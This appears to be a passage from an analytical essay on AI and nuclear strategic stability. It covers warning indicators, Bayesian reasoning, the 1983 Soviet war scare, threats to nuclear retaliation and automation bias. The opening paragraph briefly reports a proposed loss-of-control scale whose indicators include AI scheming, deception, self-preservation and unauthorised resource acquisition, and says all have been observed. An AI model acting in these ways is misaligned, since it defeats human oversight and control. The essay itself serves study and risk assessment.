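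The seven proposed indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. An indication is a documented case of one of these in a laboratory or a deployed system. The scale runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures do not work. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across different deployments, and level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm.

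An assessment of strategic instability can borrow the practices of separating indicators from indications and defining each level in writing before choosing one. Distinguishing laboratory use from deployment is also useful, because an army's trial of an AI targeting tool in a war game is much less significant than its fielding of one.

The levels themselves are harder to reuse because they rise with the number and spread of incidents, and researchers will find more incidents if more of them look. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere. To judge what another case is worth, an analyst needs to know how often such cases would turn up even if operators had their systems securely under control.

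### Likelihood ratios

Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains intelligence analysts, define an indicator as a set of observable conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the thing watched for were happening. This is a good start, but a signal can be rare in calm times and just as rare in dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio takes both into account:

likelihood ratio = P(signal, if instability is growing) / P(signal, if it is not)

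Suppose an analyst believes there is a 5% chance that instability is growing in any given period. A certain signal appears in 60% of worsening periods and in 20% of others, so its likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. (All these figures are invented.) Now imagine 1,000 periods:

- Instability is growing in 50 of them, and the signal appears in 30 of those.
- Instability is not growing in 950 of them, and the signal appears in 190 of those.

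The signal therefore appears in 220 periods, and instability is growing in 30 of them, or about 14%. The calculation is quicker in odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 19, which is again about 14%. The signal nearly triples the analyst's estimate, but it is still a false alarm about six times out of seven.

The result depends heavily on how often the signal appears in calm periods. The estimate rises only to about 7% if the signal appears in 40% of them, but to 39% if it appears in 5%. People worried about a danger tend to think hard about whether a signal fits it and much less about how often they would see the signal anyway.

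A signal's absence also has a likelihood ratio. This signal is absent from 40% of worsening periods and 80% of others, a ratio of 0.5. An analyst who looks for it and does not find it should lower the estimate from 5% to about 2.6%, but only if the analyst could have seen the signal had it been there.

Nobody has records of a thousand comparable periods, so these numbers are judgements. It is usually best to try a range of values and see whether the conclusion holds. The false-alarm rate is often easier to estimate than how often the signal appears in dangerous periods, because there are far more quiet years in which an analyst can count the signal's appearances.

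### Signals that share a cause

We can multiply the ratios of two signals only if the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether instability is growing, seeing one signal makes the other no more likely. If they are independent, two signals with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 9, which would raise the estimate from 5% to 32%.

Signals about governments are rarely independent. A president may decide to make AI a national priority, after which a ministry announces a programme and a general gives a speech about it. Because the programme and the speech both come from one decision, they are weaker evidence together than two independent signals would be. Suppose that each appears in 60% of worsening periods and 20% of others, as before, and that both appear together in 50% of worsening periods and 15% of others. The ratio for the pair is 50/15, or about 3.3, which raises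 the estimate to 15%, roughly one percentage point higher than with one signal alone.

The error grows quickly as signals are added. An analyst who multiplied the ratios of four linked signals as if they were independent would get a combined ratio of 81, and would raise the probability of instability from 5% to 81% on what might be little more than one piece of evidence. The analyst should instead ask how much more likely each new signal is under instability, *given the signals already counted*. If two newspaper stories are based on the same leak, the second adds nothing. Grabo describes how analysts receive large numbers of situation reports during a crisis, many of them repeating raw information from two days earlier.

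### Leading and lagging signals

A leading signal appears before instability has grown much, and a lagging signal appears afterwards. Leading signals are more useful because they leave time to act, but they are usually worse at distinguishing growing instability from harmless activity, because the earlier a step comes, the more innocent purposes it could serve. Grabo's example is a programme to build large numbers of submarines, which starts so long before any possible war that its relevance is doubtful. Agencies eventually dropped some preparations of this kind from their lists of signals.

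They also used to sort indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but mostly gave that up. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May, then waited there for over three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army made all its preparations in a few days. An analyst can reasonably expect some signals to come before others, but not on a fixed schedule.

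Slow publication can turn a leading signal into a lagging one. If a government publishes its budget a year after deciding to fund a new weapon, the analyst learns of the decision a year late.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker could make about as easily whether it was true or false. A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for a government unless it meant what the act implies. Grabo thinks an extraordinary military build-up is often the best evidence of intent, because states do not ordinarily pay for one without expecting to use it.

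This rule needs care when applied to AI, because an expensive data centre can also earn its owner money in peacetime. The expense of an act is informative only if the act would be wasteful under the innocent explanation. For example, a government interested only in growth would avoid taking chips from profitable companies and giving them to its armed forces.

Words can also be good evidence if the speaker does not expect the rival to hear them. A secret order to prepare for war, for example, is probably not for show, though a minister's public warning may be. American analysts had to weigh both kinds of evidence in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union appeared to fear a nuclear attack.

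### The Soviet RYAN programme

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a major conference of his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made strategic military intelligence the KGB's top priority. The programme that followed, RYAN (or VRYAN), was named after the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Much of the detail comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review based on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board produced for the White House.

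The KGB told its officers abroad to look for war plans, mobilisation and any decision by NATO leaders to start a nuclear war. Some of the things they had to watch were much more specific:

- the US president's airborne headquarters and the airfields that served it
- the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which also interested the KGB because of the question of who would succeed a dead president
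- State Department officials from deputy assistant secretary upwards, because the KGB believed they might talk
- movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and of fine jewellery and rare paintings
- in Britain, blood-donor drives, banks, slaughterhouses and post offices.

The reasoning behind some of these is understandable. A country that expected mass casualties would need blood, for example, but Britain also needs blood in peacetime.

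The KGB had also been running a computer model since 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees kept the data up to date. The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its experts considered a score of 60 safe and 70 a comfortable margin. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Politburo reportedly received monthly reports, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

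The declassified review mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words that would show who made this claim. The board found no evidence that the model was tied to any war plan and could not tell how much the scores influenced the Politburo. It suspected that a computer model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

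The basic fault was that users read the model's measure of relative strength as a measure of American intentions. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. On that assumption, a weak Soviet economy would look like a growing threat, just as actual American preparations for war would. The threshold of 40 was also a guess, because no one had ever observed what the United States did when the score reached it.

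### How the KGB's rules produced alarming reports

From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. The rule was sensible in principle because it could have given Moscow a record of when officers looked and found nothing, but officers filled the reports with whatever they had.

None of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed an attack was close. Two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was wrong. They thought the station might be partly to blame, since it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. In March 1984 the station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base, in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The same month a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report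 about cruise missiles. These reports usually arrived without context or sources, so officials in Moscow could easily have mistaken press coverage for secret intelligence.

The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. An officer who received that praise had little reason to add that such campaigns were routine. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, instructed ambassadors not to interfere with the work of intelligence officers, which made it harder for diplomats to offer a second opinion. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a cycle in which the leaders' worry led to more reports, which then increased the worry.

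The KGB's procedure failed at several points. The KGB asked for signs of war, and nothing in the board's account suggests that anyone asked for evidence against an attack, such as things an American government on the brink of war would be unlikely to do. Many of the signs were routine events with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A single event, such as the arrival of cruise missiles in Britain, could also produce several reports that looked like separate pieces of evidence. The people who knew the reports were weak had strong reasons to keep sending them.

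### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet war plans had long assumed that an attack might begin under cover of an exercise, so even a routine exercise could be a sign of war. That year NATO departed from its usual routine by testing new procedures, simulating its forces' move from normal readiness through the alert phases to general alert, and having some American aircraft taxi out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

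The Soviet response was unlike anything the West had seen in earlier exercises. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. The air force suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and units moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the forces that would use them. The alert seems to have ended on 11 November. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. The board called this decision fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told him what the Soviet activity might mean.

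American analysts then made almost the opposite mistake to the KGB's. In May and August 1984, they wrote in formal estimates that they "strongly" believed Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Their evidence included the absence of an alert across all Soviet forces. But the United States had not seen such an alert since the Second World War, so the analysts had little basis for expecting one. They also counted missing information as reassurance, assuming that a unit had not raised its readiness when they had no information either way.

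William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent President Reagan a different assessment in June 1984. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had stopped lending army trucks for the harvest, a step it had last taken before invading Czechoslovakia, and had converted tractor plants to make tanks. Casey argued that such sacrifices made Soviet expressions of fear look more genuine. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, was less convinced. He found it hard to believe that Moscow could fear an American nuclear strike, since he knew the idea was preposterous, but his knowledge of American intentions was not evidence of what Soviet leaders believed.

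In July 1985 another American estimate judged that Moscow had probably not intended its secret intelligence orders to reach the West. That judgment made it harder to dismiss the affair as propaganda.

### How dangerous was the war scare?

The 1990 review concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike, and that Washington might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983. It conceded that it was hard to gauge how deeply they had feared Able Archer. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent 12 years getting the review released, considers it proof that the war scare was real. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (2015) treats it as a damning account of how poorly American intelligence understood the Soviet Union.

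Others think the danger was overstated. According to a CIA analysis from December 1983, Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon. According to a 1987 estimate, some Soviet leaders had become more worried, but the top leaders on the whole did not see a surprise attack in peacetime as a serious prospect. A 1988 estimate added that they had not taken certain precautions that would have been appropriate if they had taken that prospect seriously. Historians still argue about this, and critics have called the debate "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis".

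The missing precautions are important evidence, because a government that expected a nuclear attack should have behaved differently from one that did not. The board answered that Soviet commanders may have prepared quietly to avoid provoking the attack they feared. That is plausible, and many of their orders do seem to have been secret. But this explanation makes the theory harder to test, because both visible and invisible preparations would fit it.

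The evidence that some Soviet leaders and senior KGB officers were truly afraid looks strong, but the evidence that anyone came close to ordering a launch is much weaker. Even if no one did, the episode counts as instability under the working definition, because some Soviet leaders had come to see a stronger reason to strike first.

The fear faded in late 1984, after the expected attack did not come. When the acting head of the London station tried to discuss the RYAN programme with a senior colleague in Moscow in January 1985, the colleague replied with an expletive. But RYAN continued, and in 1989 it still ranked third among the priorities of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm.

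The board's main recommendation was that analysts write out each serious possibility, rather than defend a single explanation, and give it two weights, the probability that it is correct and the harm if the government wrongly rejects it. In 1984 they could have listed three possibilities: Moscow was spreading propaganda, Soviet factions were exaggerating the threat in a power struggle, or the leadership was truly afraid. An analyst might reasonably have thought genuine fear the least likely. But if Washington had wrongly dismissed that fear, a provocative exercise could have helped start a nuclear war, while wrongly believing in it would probably have led to little worse than a quieter exercise than necessary.

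## Threats to nuclear retaliation

AI could most directly make a first strike more tempting by weakening the forces that deter one. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, described three ways to do this in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy the weapons before they are launched, disable the command and control systems needed to order a launch, or shoot the missiles down in flight. The attacker would probably combine these methods, because each makes up for gaps in the others.

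### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. Unlike missiles in silos, these can be hidden in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting, and moved at night. To disarm its rival, an attacker would have to find every truck, deep in hostile territory, and destroy them all within minutes or hours.

A satellite sighting of a mobile missile launcher quickly loses its value. Half an hour after the sighting, a launcher that can travel at 60 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle covers only about 79 square kilometres. Roads and terrain shrink both areas. In most public models, the attacker bombards the whole search area with a limited number of nuclear warheads, so shortening the delay between sighting and strike makes a disarming attack more practical.

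AI is well suited to finding and tracking missile launchers. American satellites, aircraft and intercepts probably already produce more data than analysts can read, and China's parades of launchers through Beijing provide many pictures for training a system to recognise them. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares combining such data to how car insurers use a phone app, which tracks location, speed and acceleration over time, to tell whether the parent or the teenager is driving. Missile crews also have habits that combined data could reveal. Horowitz adds that drones could keep launchers under constant watch. The United States plans a constellation of radar satellites, which can see through cloud and darkness, with the first launch in 2028.

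Many of the countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive faster. Doubling the speed quadruples the area the attacker has to search. In a crisis, the defender could also blind the attacker's satellites, although that would look much like the start of a war.

Israel's campaign against Iran in 2025 is a recent test of such a hunt. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes how Israel destroyed Iran's mobile launchers and missile stores. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and the next waves only tens. This was a remarkable result for a conventional war, but tens of nuclear-armed missiles would have been a catastrophe for Israel. Israeli aircraft were also able to fly over Iran, and an attacker could not count on doing the same over China. It is also unclear from the fall in launches how much AI contributed.

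### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly listen for machinery and propellers. Modern submarines are quiet enough that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software can only partly solve the problem of detecting submarines. Searching the ocean means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint sound is a submarine or noise. A network that made a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in every 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms an hour. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but then it misses the quietest submarines, which are the ones they most want to find. AI can improve this trade-off, but operators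 still have to choose between more false alarms and more missed submarines.

Submarines are also harder to find because they move. A perfect sensor that swept an entire area once would always find a stationary submarine, but a moving one may slip into water that the searcher has already covered. Under the standard formula for random search, effort equal to n full sweeps of the area finds the target with probability 1 − e^(−n), which is 63% for one sweep and 95% for three, and never reaches 100%.

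Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reaches a similar conclusion after examining technologies that might expose the submarines. Of these, only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection, and it does so gradually.

Other analysts are less confident that submarines can stay hidden. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian report, warns in its subtitle that avoiding detection "may be insuperable". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes using radar satellites to spot the wakes that submarines leave on the surface, lasers to search up to 200 metres deep in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find. Stefanick accepts that radar can sometimes detect wakes, but knows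 of no evidence that it works reliably against deep, slow-moving submarines.

The threat to submarines depends largely on how fast sensing technology improves. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. A decade would then bring a century of progress, and sensors would outpace the stealth of America's new Columbia-class submarines before the last of the twelve first deployed. The scenario has a physical basis. Superconducting sensors are extremely good at detecting the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and AI may help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make the sensors easier to use at sea. No one had confirmed such a breakthrough when the paper was written.

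Geography makes some fleets safer than others. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier for American ones to detect and have to leave ports close to US allies, so they mostly stay in "bastions", home waters protected by ships, aircraft and mines. The United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because those submarines had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the Atlantic. Its attack submarines, the main threat to the bastions, fell in number from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

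### How many launchers survive

Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each one. The expected number of survivors is 100 multiplied by the chance that any one launcher survives. If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is the chance of destroying one, raised to the power of 100. The last column gives the same calculation for a state with only 10 launchers.

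| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 35% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |

If an attacker targets 100 launchers, raising its chance of destroying each one from 50% to 90% still leaves about ten launchers on average and almost no chance of destroying them all. Even at 99%, the attacker will probably face retaliation. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, it would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

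The assumption that launchers are found independently of one another is strong, however. An AI system that learns to recognise one type of truck may find all of them, or none if a new kind of netting hides them. In an extreme case, the method finds every launcher nine times out of ten and none otherwise. The average is still 90% and the expected number of survivors is still 10 out of 100, but the chance that nothing survives rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 9 in 10. An attacker would much prefer this method to one that finds each launcher independently with 99% probability, even though the second method has a higher average.

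States have reason to keep different kinds of nuclear weapon if those weapons are unlikely to fail together. If a state has a 50% chance of losing its whole submarine force, the same chance of losing its missile trucks, and the same chance of losing its bombers, and these risks are independent, it has a 12.5% chance of losing all three. An AI breakthrough that worked against all of them at once, perhaps by reading the communications they share, would be far more dangerous than better sonar, which would threaten only the submarines.

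An attacker could learn from peacetime tracking how accurate its method is on average, but not whether a wartime order to scatter, or a decoy the defender had held back, would defeat the method entirely. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system that offered complete certainty about where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A sensible president would want to know what could make all of the system's location estimates wrong at once.

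### Shooting down the survivors

A US missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to detect a Russian or Chinese launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. It also has to tell warheads from decoys, which is hard because in space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

AI could improve missile defence by predicting trajectories better, sorting warheads from decoys and helping to design lighter interceptors. But a system that learns to recognise decoys needs data about them. Most of that data would come from watching the rival's missile tests, which the rival can stage to produce misleading data. Decoys are also usually much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites discussion in the United States of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but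 not Russia's.

A defence this limited could still matter after a first strike. In the earlier example, each of the 100 launchers carries one warhead and has an independent 90% chance of being destroyed. If interceptors then stop 80% of the remaining warheads, two get through on average. The chance that none does rises several thousandfold, from 0.003% to 13%, though those are still terrible odds for the attacker.

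The defender can respond to the attacker's missile defences with hypersonic missiles that change course, larger salvos, or weapons that avoid the defences, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing that could cross an ocean. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. But a nuclear device hidden in a foreign city would be hard to control and might start a war if anyone found it.

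### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network, and the hardest to assess.

To prevent nuclear retaliation through a cyberattack, an attacker must get in, stay undetected for months or years, and then disable enough separate systems at the same moment. AI can already find software flaws quickly, as Anthropic's Mythos model has shown. Pimpale still thinks that outright hacking of a launch-on-warning system, one designed to fire before the enemy's warheads land, is unlikely. He expects AI to be more useful for causing confusion and delay, and even a short delay might give the attacker time to destroy the missiles.

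Nuclear states can disconnect important systems from outside networks, run backups on different software and bury command posts, some of them 700 metres down. An attacker cannot rehearse against the real network because the victim might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of a first strike. It would have to practise on a model, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

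Cutting the link between leaders and their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister can tell the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to allow retaliation after its leaders were dead, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that modernising the American system will take better governance and resilience as well as new equipment.

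### Fearon's argument that deterrence would survive

In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that a disarming strike would work. He also argues that a huge economic lead from AI would not change how conflicts between nuclear powers are decided. Before 1945, he writes, serious conflicts between major powers were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers they are like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To escape this constraint, a state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

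Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics, predict a choice that a general made by tossing a coin in private, or reliably calculate the odds for an untested operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Edward Geist, a researcher whose work Fearon draws on, makes a stronger claim about the first strike. He argues that with enough decoys and too little information, combining the sensor data may be a problem that no computer could solve.

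Fearon offers countermeasures to powers that people imagine AI might have. If submarines become easy to detect in the oceans, for example, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal. He has no countermeasure against an AI that can brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

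The argument is persuasive about how a contest between well-prepared rivals would end, but weaker on what happens before then. Fearon partly concedes this, accepting that AI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed and that the rush to restore deterrence would bring its own risks.

Pimpale's reply to this kind of optimism is mostly about money. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the cost advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival, which lacks comparable AI, still pays $1 million per missile, the defender has the advantage. The countermeasures would still exist, but the weaker state could not build enough of them in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, similarly concludes that nuclear weapons only give a state without comparable AI more time.

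Pimpale's figures do not support such a large change. He forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. His evidence comes from two American rocket companies, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration 21–22%. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale forecasts large savings there too, because much of the price of a specialised part pays for design and testing.

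### Fear and small arsenals

Karl Mueller replied to Fearon that fear of a disarming strike is dangerous even if the strike would fail. RAND researchers had already raised a similar worry after a series of workshops in 2017, warning that even a modest improvement in combining data about missile locations might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security" (Government Executive, 2018). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that each nuclear power would have to assume its own weapons were at greater risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that such worries might make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

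Fearon disagrees less here than he seems to. He thinks a planned first strike out of the blue is unlikely, because few leaders would find the gamble worthwhile, but he considers mutual fear in an intense crisis a more serious possibility. In terms of the threshold for striking first, he doubts that AI will much raise F, the value of starting a war, but his argument gives less reason to think that p, each side's estimate of the chance that the other will strike, will stay low.

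Small arsenals are more vulnerable. An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher has almost no chance of destroying all 100 in a large arsenal, but a 35% chance of destroying all 10 in a small one. A modest advance in AI tracking could therefore alarm North Korea while mattering little to Russia. Even then, an attacker would have to consider North Korea's conventional missiles, which can reach Seoul. China is somewhere between Russia and North Korea. CSIS argues that China's reliance on new silos leaves its forces more vulnerable to a disarming strike in the near term than one would expect from its number of warheads. If Horowitz is right that insecure states take the greatest risks with AI in their nuclear forces, the dangers would be greatest among states with the smallest arsenals.

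### How AI could protect retaliation

The sensors a country uses to find enemy missile submarines can also find the attack submarines hunting its own, and they are much easier to install and maintain close to home. Stefanick therefore expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them. China already seems to be using sensors defensively, at least in part. Graham and Singer, in *China's Burgeoning Undersea Sensor Net Aims to Turn the Ocean Transparent*, describe a five-layer network from the seabed to space that would make it harder for US submarines to hide in the western Pacific. Clark and Walton, of the Hudson Institute, warn that such defences could stop US submarines from following Russian missile submarines or sinking a Chinese invasion fleet.

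The last example recalls the stability-instability paradox. China and Russia now use ships, aircraft and attack submarines to guard their bastions. If AI sensors and drones took over that job, those forces would be free to fight a conventional war, including one over Taiwan.

AI can also design better decoys and find flaws in a state's command networks before an enemy does. Fearon sees another benefit in the doubt that cyberattacks create. Commanders who cannot be sure the enemy is not in their systems have less confidence in any complicated operation, especially one as complicated as a disarming first strike. This helps only if both sides have that doubt, because a state that could clear intruders from its own networks while disabling its rival's would become bolder.

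### Arsenal and posture signals in late 2026

A government that feared for its deterrent might build more weapons, keep more of them ready to fire, or move them more often. But it might also do any of these things for other reasons.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual warhead count from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that at the start of 2026 the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads between them. Their usable military stockpiles made up about 9,745 of that total, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The total is still falling because there are fewer retired warheads, so the stockpile figure is the better one to track. According to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, the United States and Russia each have about 3,700 to 4,400 warheads in their stockpiles, while China's smaller arsenal is growing rapidly.

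This growth would be likely even without AI. Rivalry over Taiwan, American missile defences and the end of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, all give states reasons to build. Many launcher programmes, such as Russia's plan for ten Borei-class submarines and America's for twelve Columbia-class ones, also replace old equipment. The type of launcher might be a better signal than the number, but China's silos are ambiguous. China may be building them because it no longer trusts its truck-mounted missiles to stay hidden, or it may not be worried about AI tracking, which doesn't help an attacker target a silo whose location is already known.

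A move to launch on warning would be more serious, because it leaves less time to discover a false alarm. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a summary of the same chapter, reports 2,100–2,200 warheads on ballistic missiles at high alert, most of them American or Russian. China and India may be moving slightly in this direction. The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* quotes SIPRI's judgement that both "may now occasionally deploy" a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. But a missile submarine on patrol is of little use without its warheads, so a country that starts regular patrols will deploy more warheads in peacetime whatever it thinks of AI.

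Dispersal and patrols are harder to follow because governments hide them. Russia released video of a Borei-class submarine taking part in nuclear drills on 21 May 2026. Nuclear powers hold such exercises routinely, and the war scare of 1983 is a reason to compare an exercise with those of earlier years before treating it as a warning. Missile trucks that left their bases outside any exercise and stayed out would be better evidence of danger, but the move could mean either that a government feared an attack or that it was planning one.

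New missiles and missile tests are similarly ambiguous. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile (2026)* treats this Russian weapon, meant to fly circuitous routes for very long periods, mainly as a hedge against future missile defences and a psychological tool. Experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon, so the missile is at most evidence of a long-term worry. If Russia launched it early in a crisis to keep it safe, other governments might see the launch as a deterrent signal or as preparation for an attack.

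Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme, could also weaken a rival's ability to retaliate, by intercepting missiles that survive a first strike. Pimpale reports that the United States is pursuing interceptors in space as part of the programme, an idea it abandoned after the Cold War because of the cost. Fear of North Korea, domestic politics and the old ambition to protect the whole country can explain the programme without any plan to strike first. But Moscow and Beijing have to judge what it could do, and they will probably consider it together with the radar satellites due from 2028. Large numbers of interceptors and continuous tracking of mobile launchers would be much more threatening in combination than either alone. An American offer to cap the interceptors would be a sign of improving stability.

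The clearest signal would be an official statement that cited AI tracking as the reason for a new launcher or a higher alert level, especially if the government backed it with funding. China went part of the way in its 2021 position paper on military AI, when it warned of damage to the global strategic balance. But the phrase is broad, and China would have an interest in using it to restrain American military AI even if it thought its own missiles were safe. Researchers and former officials have given more explicit warnings. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that AI could itself become "a central driver of strategic stability". Official silence is only slightly reassuring, because a government that had just discovered that a rival could find its submarines would have good reason to keep that secret.

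## Faster decisions, automation and machine error

AI could also bring two rivals closer to war by giving one of them a false picture of events, even if both sides' missile launchers all stay hidden. The result could be unintended escalation, in which a conflict grows beyond what either side meant to start. A false warning moves a government closer to the threshold for striking first by raising p, its estimate of the chance that its rival will attack, even though the rival has changed nothing.

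### Time pressure and automation bias

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as the flame of a launch. Petrov had only minutes, but he could check the system's output against what he knew from other sources.

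AI can shorten the time for this kind of reasoning. If an army can find and strike targets in minutes instead of hours, its opponent has less time to work out whether a suspicious movement is the start of an attack. AI can also get reports to a government's own commanders sooner, and a commander who receives one an hour early could spend that hour checking it. But a commander who expects the rival to use the hour will be reluctant to wait, so one side's speed pushes the other to decide faster.

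People in a hurry may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

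In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not carry over to trained officers, but it suggests that a short introduction to AI could make staff worse at catching its mistakes.

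Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. In an invented example, a system screens 10,000 ships, one of which carries parts for nuclear weapons, and flags that ship and 1% of the others. It flags about 101 ships, so each flagged ship has about a 1% chance of carrying the parts. An independent check that clears 95% of the wrongly flagged ships leaves five of them and the ship with the parts, which raises the chance to about 17%. A second independent check of the same quality raises it to about 80%. But if the second check only puts the same question to a similar model, that model may repeat the error, in which case the check adds almost nothing.

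### Interacting systems and mistaken blame

Automated systems on opposite sides could also escalate in response to each other. Suppose each side's system responds to any rise in the other's alert level with a rise r times as large. If r is 0.5, an initial rise of 1 and all the responses to it add up to 2 across both sides. If r is 0.9, the total is 10. If r is above 1, the responses keep growing, and at 1.2 the tenth response is about six times the size of the initial rise. Automation could be dangerous even if it leaves r unchanged, because software might go through ten responses in ten seconds when diplomats would take ten days.

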